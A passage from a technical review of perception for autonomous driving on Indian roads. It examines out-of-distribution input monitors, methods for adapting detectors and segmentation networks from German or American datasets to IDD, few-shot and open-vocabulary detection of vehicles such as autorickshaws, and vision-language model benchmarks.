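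Here μ_k is the centre of cloud k, Σ_k describes its width and shape, and π_k is its share of the total. The score is the logarithm of the density p(f). With two equal clouds of standard deviation 1 at (4, 0) and (0, 4), the density at (3, 3) is about 1% of the density at either centre.

The density is a rough estimate because a single cloud in 1,024 dimensions has more than half a million parameters, and Cityscapes has only 2,975 training images. Keser and colleagues choose the number of clouds with a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

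A **normalising flow** is a network that learns a reversible function g, which rearranges the training vectors into a standard bell-shaped distribution around zero. The density of the original vector is then

p(f) = N(g(f) | 0, I) × |det J|

The determinant of J, the matrix of g's derivatives, corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space around f. The flow consists of layers that leave one part of the vector, x₁, unchanged and use it to rescale and shift the other part, x₂:

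y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = x₂ exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

Small neural networks compute s and t. If the second feature is usually about twice the first in the training images, the flow can learn s = 0 and t = −2x₁, which moves a typical vector (1, 2) to (1, 0). An unusual vector (1, 6) moves to (1, 4), which is four standard deviations from the centre in the second feature, so its density is about 3,000 times lower than the typical vector's.

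Fitting these models requires no images of Indian roads or unknown objects. Keser and colleagues then use a few OOD images, as well as familiar ones, to set the alarm threshold.

### Indian streets and obstacles on German streets

In-distribution is the positive class here, so FPR95 is the share of OOD frames that the monitor classifies as in-distribution. The table shows the two best encoders from each of four families. Grounding DINO is the text-prompted detector mentioned earlier, but the monitor uses only its image encoder.

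| Encoder | IDD, mixture | IDD, flow | Lost and Found, mixture | Lost and Found, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN50x64 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Grounding DINO SwinB | 0.01 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
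| Grounding DINO SwinT | 0.05 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Most of the encoders let almost no Indian frames pass. The clear exception is DINO ViT-B/16, which lets through about a quarter.

Lost and Found is a harder test. It shows traffic cones, lost cargo and other small hazards on German streets. Conditions are similar to those in Cityscapes, so the objects are the main difference. The best FPR95 is 0.16. With DINOv2 ViT-L/14, the monitor rejects almost every Indian frame but accepts about half of the German frames with obstacles.

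Keser and colleagues also tested the obstacle images from *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, which also show mostly small objects on the road, but in surroundings and weather that differ from Cityscapes. FPR95 is 0 or 0.01 for every encoder except DINO ViT-B/16 with the flow. Keser and colleagues attribute the near-perfect scores on this set and on IDD to the combination of new objects and new conditions. But most of the signal probably comes from the surroundings, because the monitors do much worse on obstacles in familiar surroundings.

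Even the Lost and Found scores may partly reflect the streets rather than the obstacles. The test doesn't include the same streets without obstacles, so it can't show whether the monitor would have accepted those streets.

Another set, Bravo-Synobj, does keep the street and camera the same, because it consists of Cityscapes images into which an image generator has painted new objects. Grounding DINO SwinB with a flow has an FPR95 of 0.02 on this set, while the other seven encoders range from 0.20 to 0.80 with a flow. The generator may leave traces that make these images easier to detect, as pasting did in the tests with animals. That would explain why the best monitor does better on painted objects than on real ones.

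The pretrained encoders still improve on older methods. Keser and colleagues applied seven existing OOD scores to a Cityscapes-trained segmentation network and tested them on Lost and Found. The best, GradNorm, which uses the network's gradients, had an FPR95 of 0.43, while entropy had 0.88. The paper gives no IDD results for these scores, so it doesn't show whether rejecting Indian frames requires a pretrained encoder.

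### Removing the least familiar Indian frames

A monitor is more useful if it rejects the frames on which the perception system makes the most mistakes. To test whether a monitor does this, Keser and colleagues ran three Cityscapes-trained versions of the segmentation network DeepLabv3+ on IDD's test images. They ranked the images by familiarity, using Grounding DINO SwinB and a normalising flow, and removed the least familiar ones in steps. The table gives the mIoU on the remaining images.

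| Indian images kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.58 | 45.85 | 34.22 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.73 | 46.81 | 35.40 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

The mIoU rises at every step for all three networks, so the familiarity score ranks risk to some extent. But the improvement with ResNet-50 is less than six points and requires discarding three quarters of the images. The most familiar quarter is still segmented poorly. The DeepLabV3 network trained jointly on Cityscapes and IDD, discussed earlier, scored 82.5 on IDD, although the two tests may differ in other ways.

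Mean accuracy, the average share of each category's pixels that the network labels correctly, improves less than mIoU. It rises from 62.8 to 65.2 with ResNet-50, and for the other two networks it falls slightly at the last step. IoU also counts pixels wrongly assigned to a category, so it depends more on which other objects are in the images. Part of the gain in mIoU may therefore come from a different mix of objects in the familiar images. The paper doesn't report that mix or compare the ranking with a simpler one, such as one based on the segmentation network's own entropy.

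The filtering test also uses a different threshold from the detection test, so a car can't get both results with one setting. The same monitor has an FPR95 of 0 on IDD, so at the detection threshold it rejects practically all Indian frames, including the most familiar quarter. To keep that quarter, Keser and colleagues had to set a much looser threshold based on the Indian images themselves.

### Recognising a dataset instead of a danger

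An FPR95 of 0 on Indian roads doesn't show that a monitor would make a car safe there, because the detection test doesn't measure whether unfamiliar frames lead to dangerous errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a perfect OOD monitor as one that flags every input from outside the training distribution and no others. It points out that an evaluation based on this definition doesn't depend on the network being monitored.

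Suppose a segmentation network makes a dangerous error in 100 of 1,000 Indian frames. A monitor that rejects all 1,000 catches every error, but it also rejects the 900 harmless frames. If a new network makes only ten dangerous errors, the monitor's FPR95 stays the same.

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested the link between novelty and error directly. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to the internal features of LaneSegNet, a network that draws lane maps from camera images, and checked whether unusual features predicted inaccurate maps. The AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.73, depending on the features. A monitor trained on examples of past errors, using only the lanes the network had drawn, reached 0.825. Novelty therefore helps predict error, but less well than the network's output does. The features came from the driving network rather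 than a separate encoder, so the figures may not apply exactly to Keser and colleagues' monitors.

If the monitors on IDD don't mainly respond to danger, they may respond to the camera, the city or the sky. As in the accuracy tests, all three change together between Cityscapes and IDD, and any consistent difference could be enough for a monitor to separate the datasets.

Other results from Keser and colleagues show that a change in appearance alone can trigger an alarm, without a new place or a new category. In the ACDC dataset, each image taken in bad weather or at night has a counterpart from the same place in clear conditions. With the clear images as the familiar set, Grounding DINO SwinB with a flow has an FPR95 of 0.02 at night and 0.04 in snow.

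The same monitor flags almost all images with artificial raindrops on the lens, but it accepts 35% of ACDC's rain images, which mostly show wet roads. Keser and colleagues suggest that some encoders are more sensitive to changes at the camera than to subtle changes in the environment. A different lens or image sensor could also trigger the monitor, though this comparison doesn't test that.

*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) applied Mahalanobis distance to four driving datasets and found that a dataset can be out-of-distribution as a whole even though its individual images remain difficult to judge. The paper acknowledges that differences in sensors, scenes and image quality make the comparison unfair, and suggests retraining the networks on a mixture of datasets.

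The clearest measurement of this effect comes from outside driving. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) trained OOD detectors for image classifiers using examples of OOD images. They tested each detector on new images from an OOD dataset used in its training, then on an OOD dataset it had never seen. For a simple linear detector, average AUROC fell from 98.9 to 91.7 with ImageNet classifiers and from 94.5 to 74.7 with classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. On CIFAR-100, a score that required no OOD examples reached 80.8, which was better than the trained detector did on unseen datasets. Most of the apparent gain from training came from learning to recognise particular datasets.

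Keser and colleagues' density models can't learn what IDD looks like in this way, because they are fitted only to familiar images. But they may treat too narrow a range of images as familiar. An ordinary German dataset recorded by another team with another camera would test this, but the paper doesn't include one. If a monitor rejected those images too, it would have learned to recognise Cityscapes rather than safe driving conditions.

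### Controls for the camera and for unknown objects

The clearest way to separate the effect of the camera from the effect of the country is to use the same two cameras in both countries and fit the monitor to only one of the four camera-country combinations.

| | German streets | Indian streets |
|---|---|---|
| First camera | Familiar images | Only the country changes |
| Second camera | Only the camera changes | Both change |

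The existing test on IDD compares German streets filmed with one camera with Indian streets filmed with another. If the monitor also rejects German streets filmed with the second camera, a good score on IDD is weak evidence that it recognises Indian traffic. If it accepts those but rejects Indian streets filmed with the first camera, the country itself must affect its decisions. Researchers would have to match the weather and time of day, or the monitor might respond to the light.

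A second control would use only Indian images and compare frames with unknown objects to frames without them. IDD's pixel labels show which frames contain autorickshaws or animals. An AUROC near 0.5 between the two groups would mean the score doesn't respond to those objects, even if it separates India from Germany perfectly. Frames with autorickshaws probably come more often from busy city streets, so the comparison should use frames from the same drive.

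Researchers could run a version of this test on Laskar and colleagues' benchmark for Indian roads, described earlier. They would fit the density model to most of the benchmark's training images, which contain no unusual objects, then check whether the test images with such objects score lower than the training images left out of the fit. This would also show how well the monitor works once it has been fitted to Indian scenery.

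No published study appears to have run either control on Indian roads. Splitting nuScenes into American and Singaporean scenes could test the effect of a new country without a new camera, though only on structured roads. *Deep Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification via Weight Entropy Maximization* (2023) changes factors separately in CityCam, a set of images from fixed traffic cameras. One test trains on five cameras and treats five others in the same city as out-of-distribution, while separate tests cover large buses and weather. These tests show that such splits are practical, but a fixed camera always has the same background, so switching between fixed cameras is not equivalent to changing the camera on a moving car.

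Researchers also disagree about whether a monitor should reject images of roads from outside its training dataset. In *Situation Monitor*, Qutub, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) argue that a detector trained on the German KITTI dataset ought to generalise to BDD100K, Cityscapes and Lyft, so a monitor should flag only images from entirely different settings, such as the everyday photographs in COCO.

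Their monitor duplicates the detector's final layers and trains the two copies to give similar outputs for boxes around real objects and different outputs for other boxes. A large difference between the outputs on a new image suggests an unfamiliar setting. The version trained on KITTI has an AUROC of 98.3 and an FPR95 of 10.3% when COCO is the OOD set and OOD is the positive class. Its scores for the other driving datasets overlap with those for KITTI, as intended.

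However, Qutub and colleagues didn't measure how well the detector works on the driving datasets that the monitor accepts. Other detectors lose much of their accuracy when moved from one driving dataset to another, as UNCOVER did between Cityscapes and BDD100K. Accepting every road image can therefore match the detector's errors as poorly as rejecting every Indian one. Under either definition, a monitor for IDD should be judged against the detector's errors on individual frames.

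### Detecting that a car has left its approved conditions

The best argument for input monitors is that they can detect when a car has left its operational design domain (the roads, weather and speeds for which the manufacturer has approved automated driving). This is simpler than judging whether a particular object is dangerous. A system tested only in German cities shouldn't drive unsupervised in Hyderabad, even if many individual frames are safe. A monitor that recognises the city or the dust is therefore useful, as long as it doesn't also raise an alarm whenever the manufacturer changes the camera.

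This task is also easier because the monitor can combine many frames. Suppose it checks one frame per second for a minute. With DINO ViT-B/16, the weakest encoder in the table, it would reject about 44 of 60 Indian frames but only about three of 60 Cityscapes frames. Requiring 20 rejections before raising an alarm would separate the two in most cases. However, neighbouring frames resemble one another, so a long tunnel in Germany could still cause a false alarm.

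Errors matter much more when a monitor judges single frames. The threshold for FPR95 rejects 5% of familiar images by design. Grounding DINO SwinB processes about 16 full-size frames per second on a server graphics card, so a car that reacted to every rejection would get nearly one false alarm per second in ordinary German traffic, though the alarms would probably come in clusters. CLIP's smaller encoders process more than 60 frames per second but miss more of the obstacles in Lost and Found.

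The monitor is also practical because it needs only the camera image and a sample of the driving network's training images. Many OOD methods require the network's internal features or raw scores, which a supplier may keep secret. An outside monitor can also stay in place when the manufacturer updates the driving network, as long as the approved conditions and training data still match. Advani and colleagues' results suggest adding the network's ordinary output where it is available, since it predicted errors better than novelty did and also requires no access to the internal features.

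Keser and colleagues also argue that judging the whole image is more practical than judging every pixel, because with so many pixels some false alarms are almost unavoidable. They add that one unusual thing in a frame makes others likely, so the system should recheck the entire scene. This reasoning is convincing for fog or a foreign city, but less so for a cone on an otherwise normal German street, where the car needs to know the cone's position to steer around it.

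*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats OOD detection as one part of monitoring a system in use, alongside checks on the sensors, data flow and the model's output. It also distinguishes single unusual inputs from a shift that shows up over many inputs. Such a shift can be a reason to retrain the model and revise the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe in its approved conditions.

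An alarm helps only if the car has a safe response to it. Keser and colleagues' filtering test removes the rejected images, which they acknowledge is equivalent to assuming that the car always hands over successfully to a driver who never makes mistakes. As alternatives, they suggest stopping the car or consulting a slower, more capable model. A car can plan a handover in advance at the border of an approved area. But if the monitor rejected every frame in the middle of Hyderabad and there was no driver on board, the car would have to stop in dense traffic even though its perception system might have missed some of the vehicles around it.

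## Adapting a detector to Indian roads

An input monitor can detect that a car has left its approved area, but the car also needs a perception system that works in the new area. A developer with enough labelled Indian images can train a detector from scratch, which works well for autorickshaws and most other common vehicles. Adaptation instead starts with a system trained in another country. This approach should need fewer labels or less training, and ideally the system stays accurate on the original roads.

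### A separate output head for each country

Bhargava adapted a Faster R-CNN from BDD100K to IDD without reusing the American images. The main obstacle is **catastrophic forgetting**. Training on Indian images changes the same weights that hold what the detector learned from American roads.

The adapted detector has two versions of its final stage, called heads. One assigns the American categories and the other assigns IDD's 15, but both use the same image features and candidate boxes. The label lists don't have to match, so the Indian head can include autorickshaws without any change to the American head. Only one head runs at a time, so the system needs information about which country it is in to select the right one.

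Bhargava first trains only the Indian head and keeps the rest of the network frozen. Once that head stops improving, Bhargava gradually unfreezes other parts, starting with the part that proposes candidate boxes and then the feature pyramid, which combines feature maps of different resolutions.

Each part l also has its own learning rate η_l, which sets how far its weights θ_l move at each step:

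new θ_l = old θ_l − η_l × (gradient of the error with respect to θ_l)

The run that updates the most layers uses a base learning rate of 0.001 for the head, 0.0004 for the proposal network and 0.0002 for the feature pyramid. The same gradient thus moves a weight in the pyramid a fifth as far as one in the head. The lower rates limit changes to the shared parts, which the head for American roads still uses.

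The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Parts trained on Indian images | Epochs | mAP on IDD | mAP on BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| New head only | 5 | 24.3 | 45.7 |
| Head and proposal network | 9 | 24.9 | 45.0 |
| Head, proposal network and feature pyramid | 1 | 24.9 | 45.2 |
| Head, proposal network and feature pyramid | 10 | 25.9 | 43.3 |
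| Separate detector trained on IDD alone | – | 31.6 | – |

The 45.7 in the first row could not change, because training only the Indian head alters nothing that the American head uses. With features learned from American roads and everyday photographs, the detector scores 24.3 on IDD, about three quarters of the score of the detector trained on IDD, even though several of the Indian categories are new.

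Updating more layers raises the detector's score by 1.6 points on IDD but lowers it by 2.4 on BDD100K. In the first epoch with all three parts active, the detector gains about as much on IDD as it loses on BDD100K. Over the next nine epochs, it gains one more point on IDD and loses almost two more on BDD100K. A developer who cares only about India would accept that, but the frozen version might be better for a detector used in both India and the United States.

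The best adapted version still scores 5.7 points below the detector trained on IDD alone. One likely reason is that the backbone, the large network that extracts the image features, was not updated on Indian images. Bhargava does not list it among the parts that were. The IDD-only detector's score of 31.6 is also modest, since the Faster R-CNN that Singh and colleagues trained on the same 15 categories reached 42.2.

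Bhargava gives no score for the American detector on IDD before it was trained on Indian data, so the study doesn't measure how far the score fell with the change of country or how much of that loss adaptation recovered. The study also includes no run in which all layers train at the same rate, so the table can't show how much forgetting the lower rates prevented.

### Learning countries one after another

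Other experiments do show severe forgetting. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*, a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes scores 61.5 mIoU on that dataset. After further ordinary training on images of bad weather and darkness, its Cityscapes score drops to 41.6.

In *Multi-Domain Incremental Learning for Semantic Segmentation*, Garg, Saluja and colleagues (2021) studied the geographic version of the problem by training a network on Cityscapes, BDD100K and IDD in that order. Ordinary training on each new country's images sharply reduced the network's accuracy on the earlier countries. Retraining on all the old and new images together would avoid this, but the old ones may be proprietary or no longer available.

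Their alternative goes further than Bhargava's separate heads by giving each country its own small adapters inside the feature extractor as well as its own output stage. All countries share the main filters, which are trained at a learning rate 100 times lower than that of the country-specific parts. About 79% of the parameters are shared.

An additional loss helps to preserve the old knowledge without the old images. During training on IDD, the network also processes each Indian image through its German and American paths. The loss penalises any difference between the output of these paths and the output they gave before Indian training began:

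loss for shared weights = error on Indian labels + λ × (change in the older paths' predictions)

The weight λ sets how strongly the network must preserve its old behaviour. If the German path used to give a vehicle a 70% chance of being a car and a 30% chance of being a truck, it should still do so, even if the vehicle is really an autorickshaw. The old predictions needn't be correct, because they serve only as a record of what the German path did before the shared filters changed.

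The 2025 paper on bad weather presents Progressive Semantic Segmentation, which keeps a complete segmentation network for each dataset and shares no weights between them. Each dataset also has a tiny autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. For a new image, the system runs all the autoencoders and uses the segmentation network for the dataset whose autoencoder has the smallest reconstruction error.

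With one network for Cityscapes and one for IDD, this gives an mIoU of 80.2 on Cityscapes and 71.8 on IDD. Choosing the correct network by hand gives 80.6 and 72.9, so wrong selections cost only about a point on Indian images. (The score of 82.5 on IDD for joint training, mentioned earlier, covers 19 labels, while 71.8 covers 26.)

Selection is quick, but storage grows with every new country. Like the input monitors, an autoencoder may respond to the camera instead of the country. An image from a third country would still go to whichever network had the lowest error, because the method cannot reject all of them.

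### New vehicles from five or ten examples

All of these methods use thousands of labelled Indian images. In few-shot detection, a detector must learn a new category from a handful of examples, which matters for vehicles that are rare even in India.

Majee and colleagues set up two such tests on IDD. **IDD-10** uses ten ordinary categories, of which the detector learns seven from plentiful data and the other three from a few examples. The three are bicycle, bus and truck in one version, and autorickshaw, motorcycle and truck in the other. **IDD-OS** keeps all ten as familiar categories and adds tractor, street cart, water tanker and excavator from the vehicle fallback label. The researchers left out cranes because they never saw one on the drivable part of the road.

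The detector first trains on the familiar categories, then on five or ten examples of every category, including the familiar ones. The training data for the familiar categories also come from IDD, so the tests measure how well a detector already trained on Indian roads learns another type of vehicle, not how well one trained on German or American roads adapts to Indian ones.

Two of the methods in the table below, Meta-RCNN and Add-Info, use a second network that turns the examples of a category into a feature vector. The detector then uses this vector to emphasise matching features in the test image. FsDet takes a simpler approach and compares the features f of a candidate box with a learned vector w_c for each category:

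score for category c = β × cos(f, w_c)

The cosine depends only on the angle between the vectors, so a familiar category can't score highest merely because training on thousands of examples has made its vector longer.

*Meta Guided Metric Learner for Overcoming Class Confusion* (Majee, Subramanian and Agrawal, 2021) combines the two approaches in a method called MGML. *Attention Guided Cosine Margin For Overcoming Class-Imbalance in Few-Shot Road Object Detection* (Agarwal, Majee and colleagues, 2021) starts from FSCE, which trains features of the same category to be similar and those of different categories to be distinct. The paper's method, AGCM, mixes the features of each candidate box with those of similar boxes, then trains the classifier with a margin.

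The margin subtracts 0.2 from the cosine of the correct category during training. Suppose a tractor has a cosine of 0.6 with the tractor vector and 0.5 with the truck vector. With β = 20, the scores are 12 and 10, and the softmax gives "tractor" a probability of 88%. The margin reduces the cosine with the tractor vector to 0.4, which lowers the score to 8 and the probability to 12%. The error is then large, so training continues to separate the two categories.

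The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Method | IDD-OS, new categories, 5 examples | IDD-OS, new categories, 10 examples | IDD-OS, familiar categories, 10 examples | IDD-10 with bicycle, bus and truck as new, 10 examples | IDD-10 with autorickshaw, motorcycle and truck as new, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-RCNN | 4.3 | 6.4 | 24.0 | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Add-Info | 18.2 | 28.8 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
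| FsDet | 23.6 | 39.8 | 47.8 | 22.1 | 22.8 |
| FSCE | 39.1 | 51.6 | 45.5 | 16.4 | 14.7 |
| MGML | 28.0 | 48.0 | 41.5 | 17.2 | 18.6 |
| AGCM | 45.5 | 58.0 | 51.5 | 22.1 | 24.8 |

With ten training examples per category, AGCM scores 58.0 on the four unusual vehicles, higher than on the familiar categories, but only 24.8 on autorickshaws, motorcycles and trucks. The Faster R-CNN that Singh and colleagues trained on the full data averages 71 on those three, so ten examples per category give about a third of the accuracy that thousands do.

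It is odd that a detector learns excavators more easily than trucks. Object size probably explains part of this, because Majee and colleagues put only vehicles larger than 100 × 100 pixels in the four new categories, while the IDD-10 categories include small, distant objects. Background training may also contribute. Autorickshaws and motorcycles are common in IDD, so if they appeared without labels in the first stage, the detector was trained thousands of times to ignore them before it received its ten examples. A detector first trained on German roads would not have this problem.

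The results for the unusual vehicles also rest on little data, since IDD has only a few dozen water tankers and excavators of that size. The choice of the ten examples matters too. On Pascal VOC, AGCM scored 59.9 on one set of new categories with the standard ten examples, but averaged 54.8 over ten random choices. Agarwal and colleagues give no such average for IDD. They chose the margin by its effect on the IDD-OS scores, which slightly favours their method.

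Scores for the same method also vary between papers. Majee and colleagues originally reported 37.0 for FsDet and 36.0 for Add-Info on the new IDD-OS categories, nearly a tie. The two later papers list 28.8 for Add-Info and 39.8 for FsDet, although one of them also repeats the older 37.0. AGCM's six-point lead over FSCE is therefore less certain than it appears.

Detection of the familiar categories gets worse in every case. Agarwal and colleagues' detector had an mAP of 63.4 on the ten familiar categories before learning the four new vehicles, compared with 51.5 after AGCM and 45.5 after FSCE. Even the smaller drop, about 12 points, is a large loss in exchange for recognising vehicles such as tractors. Bhargava's approach of leaving the old head unchanged would avoid this loss, but when two heads work on the same road, both may assign the same vehicle to one of their own categories. Majee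 and colleagues found that the few-shot detector often confused water tankers with cars.

### Adapting without Indian labels

Collecting images by driving through Hyderabad with a camera is much cheaper than labelling them. Unsupervised adaptation uses the unlabelled images together with labelled ones from other countries.

*BoMuDANet* (Kothandaraman, Chandra and Manocha, 2020) adapts segmentation to Indian roads. Its labelled sources in the main experiment are Cityscapes, BDD100K and images from the video game GTA V. The method first trains a separate segmentation network for each source, alongside a second network, called a discriminator, that learns to distinguish segmentation maps of Indian images from those of source images. The segmentation network learns to produce maps that the discriminator can't tell apart. If the segmentation network succeeds, its maps of Indian streets have the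 same general structure as its maps of streets in the source images.

The method then selects the source that the discriminator finds hardest to distinguish from India, which was BDD100K, and continues training that network with three kinds of error:

- the difference between its output on American images and their correct labels
- the difference between its output on Indian images and **pseudo-labels**, which are the best guesses of the network from the previous round
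- the difference between its output on Indian images and the outputs of the networks adapted from the other sources

After each round, the improved network produces new pseudo-labels for the next round of training. Pseudo-labels work best when most of them are right. If the network consistently labels muddy verges as road, the pseudo-labels repeat the mistake, and only the other two terms can correct it.

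| Labelled source | mIoU on IDD | Pixel accuracy on IDD |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 38.5 | 86.7 |
| BDD100K | 38.3 | 86.7 |
| GTA V | 35.9 | 84.6 |
| All three, with BoMuDANet | 39.2 | 87.2 |

Combining the sources improves mIoU by only 0.7 points over the best single source. The single-source networks were also adapted, so this comparison doesn't show how much adaptation itself helps. But an mIoU of 39 is far below the 70 or more that networks of the same type (DRN-D-38) reached after training on Indian labels, even allowing for somewhat different label lists.

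#### Why 87% accuracy goes with an mIoU of 39

The abstract of *BoMuDANet* reports 87.18% accuracy, which sounds much better than the same network's mIoU of 39.2. Pixel accuracy is the share of all pixels labeled correctly, so large areas such as road and sky dominate it, whereas mIoU weights all categories equally.

Suppose an image has 900 road pixels and 100 motorcycle pixels, and a network labels every pixel as road. Its pixel accuracy is 90%, even though a car relying on it would not detect any motorcycles. The IoU is 90% for road and zero for motorcycles, so the mIoU is 45%.

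BoMuDANet's scores have the same pattern. The IoU is 94 for sky and 93 for road, but 13 for motorcycles, 11 for riders and 5 for traffic lights. Motorcycles are among the most common vehicles in India, so their low score matters more than the average reflects.

The relation between pixel accuracy and mIoU also depends on the label list. Renji, Kruthika K and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Scene Understanding for Autonomous Navigation in Unstructured Environments*, trained a U-Net, a common segmentation network, on IDD's seven broadest labels. It has a pixel accuracy of 88.9%, close to BoMuDANet's, but an mIoU of 59.8. These labels group motorcycles with cars, so confusing the two doesn't count as an error.

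#### Autorickshaws as uncertain cars

None of BoMuDANet's sources has a label for autorickshaws. Kothandaraman and colleagues therefore specify in advance which known categories, such as cars, an autorickshaw resembles. If the network assigns one of these labels to a pixel with confidence below a threshold, the system changes the label to "autorickshaw". The threshold is typically 80 to 90% of the highest confidence for that category.

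This depends on the assumption that Angus and colleagues tested, that networks are less certain about autorickshaws than about cars. The resulting IoU for autorickshaws is 11.9, equivalent to two regions of equal size sharing only about a fifth of their area. BUDA, a competing method, scores 18.5 on the new categories, although its mIoU on the known ones is two points lower.

The tables in Kothandaraman and colleagues' paper don't support their claim that the method recognises new categories without losing accuracy on the old ones. In the version with the autorickshaw rule, the IoU falls from 62 to 59 for cars, from 47 to 37 for trucks and from 39 to 22 for buses. The rule presumably relabelled many uncertain bus pixels as autorickshaws. Some of the drop could also come from the scoring, if the first evaluation ignored autorickshaw pixels and the second counted them. The summary table pairs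 the higher score on known categories with the autorickshaw score, as if one version of the system had achieved both.

In the paper's user study, 30 of 47 participants preferred the segmentation of an autorickshaw to that of an ordinary object. But each participant saw only a pair of images, so the result is weak evidence of how often the method finds autorickshaws.

### Naming the autorickshaw

Open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO and YOLO-World seem to make this kind of guesswork unnecessary, because a user can add a category by typing its name. Roughly, such a detector compares an image region's features with features computed from the name, much as FsDet compares a box with a vector learned from ten examples. If the training data paired enough pictures of autorickshaws with the word "autorickshaw", the detector may need no Indian labels.

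The correct name must also match the region better than the other names in the prompt do. If the region matches "car" slightly better than "autorickshaw", the detector makes the same error as one with a closed label set. The user also has to think of the name beforehand. If the prompt includes "autorickshaw" but not "handcart", a handcart remains an unknown object, so the prompt is still a closed list for each drive, although it is easy to extend.

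A general prompt such as "object on the street" could let a detector find objects nobody thought to name. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tests this with objects that an image generator inserted into street images. Grounding DINO missed some of them, even with the confidence threshold lowered to 0.1.

The wording of the prompt matters too. In *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection* (2024), Grounding DINO did consistently well with short prompts. But with the prompt "unexpected items abandoned scattered along a road", its AP on a subset of Lost and Found was only 15.8, even by a lenient version of the metric. Another detector, MDETR, reached 38.9 with the same prompt. YOLO-World did well on medium and large objects but much worse on small ones.

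These tests used unusual objects on Western roads or artificial ones, so they don't show how well the detectors find autorickshaws. Autorickshaws should be easier to detect than animals because they appear about three times as tall in IDD, on average. Typing "cow" may therefore work less well than typing "autorickshaw", even though "cow" is the more familiar word.

A direct test would run such a detector on IDD using all IDD category names and compare its AP for autorickshaws with the 74 that Faster R-CNN reached after training on them. The test should also include the names "auto", "rickshaw" and "tuk-tuk", because a low score for one name could be due to the vocabulary of the training captions rather than the detector's ability to recognise the vehicle.

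Open-vocabulary detectors already help label images of Indian roads. *RoadscapesQA* (Iyer, Rathinagiriswaran and Jyothikamalesh S, 2026) used YOLO-World to draw the first boxes around common objects, such as cars, trucks, buses and motorcycles, in road images from southern India. Four people then checked and corrected the boxes. The paper doesn't report how many corrections they made, which would have helped measure the detector's accuracy.

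Labelling by hand also remains practical. For *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models*, 565 college students labelled the traffic-camera images from Bengaluru. A company that plans to operate in India could afford a similar effort, and the resulting detector wouldn't depend on the wording of a prompt.

### Questions about Indian roads for vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in words. Iyer and colleagues tested four such models on their dataset of dashboard-camera images from the cities of Coimbatore and Kochi and the highway between them. The images cover day and night and include blur, glare and reflections. None of the models had been trained on the dataset.

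The questions fall into three groups of 500. The first covers the number or presence of objects, the second an object's colour or category, and the third the surroundings, such as the time of day or traffic density. The score for the first group is the share of exactly correct answers. For the other two, it is the similarity between the given and correct answers, computed from numerical representations of the text.

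| Model | Counting and presence, accuracy | Object description, similarity | Surroundings, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| PaliGemma | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The first group also includes yes-or-no questions, such as whether there are more cars than trucks. Guessing would answer about half of those correctly, so an accuracy of 0.67 doesn't mean that Phi-3.5 counts correctly in two thirds of scenes.

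The similarity scores are even harder to interpret. "Red" and "blue" are related words, so a wrong colour can score fairly high, and a correct answer may lose points because it is in a long sentence. Some questions also give an object's position as coordinates, and a model that misreads the coordinates will describe the wrong object even if it recognises everything in the image.

Iyer and colleagues classify 51 to 62% of the answers about objects as hallucinations, which for these questions only means that the answer's similarity to the correct one was below a threshold. The common errors they report include wrong colours and categories. The rate for answers about the surroundings is only 6 to 7% for Phi-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models are evidently much better at describing a scene than at identifying one vehicle in it, and driving depends more on identifying vehicles.

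The test includes no Western images with the same questions, so it doesn't measure a shift between countries, and the models might do equally badly in Germany. The dataset labels 1,217 rickshaws, but the paper gives no separate score for them. All four models date from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Whether India is still out-of-distribution

An autorickshaw is an unknown object to a detector trained only on Cityscapes, but it may not be to a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. If some of those images show autorickshaws with the right caption, the category is in-distribution, and semantic shift can't explain a failure to detect one in IDD.

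A vehicle may still look unfamiliar to a model trained on web photographs. People tend to photograph vehicles from close up and in good light, while a car's camera records them from far away, in dust and half hidden behind a bus. German streets seen from a dashboard may differ from typical web pictures in many of the same ways, so the change from web photographs to driving images could matter more for such a model than the change from Germany to India.

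Whether an image is out-of-distribution also depends on which part of the system is being considered. Keser and colleagues' monitors used CLIP, whose training images from the web may well include Indian streets, yet they rejected every frame from IDD. They could do this because they compared each frame with Cityscapes rather than with all of CLIP's training data.

IDD has been public since 2018, so newer models may have been trained on its images, and a high score could partly reflect memorization. Researchers who can't inspect a model's training data could compare its score on Indian images recorded after its training ended with its score on equally recent German ones. For each country, they would also need the score of a detector trained on local labels and tested on local images.
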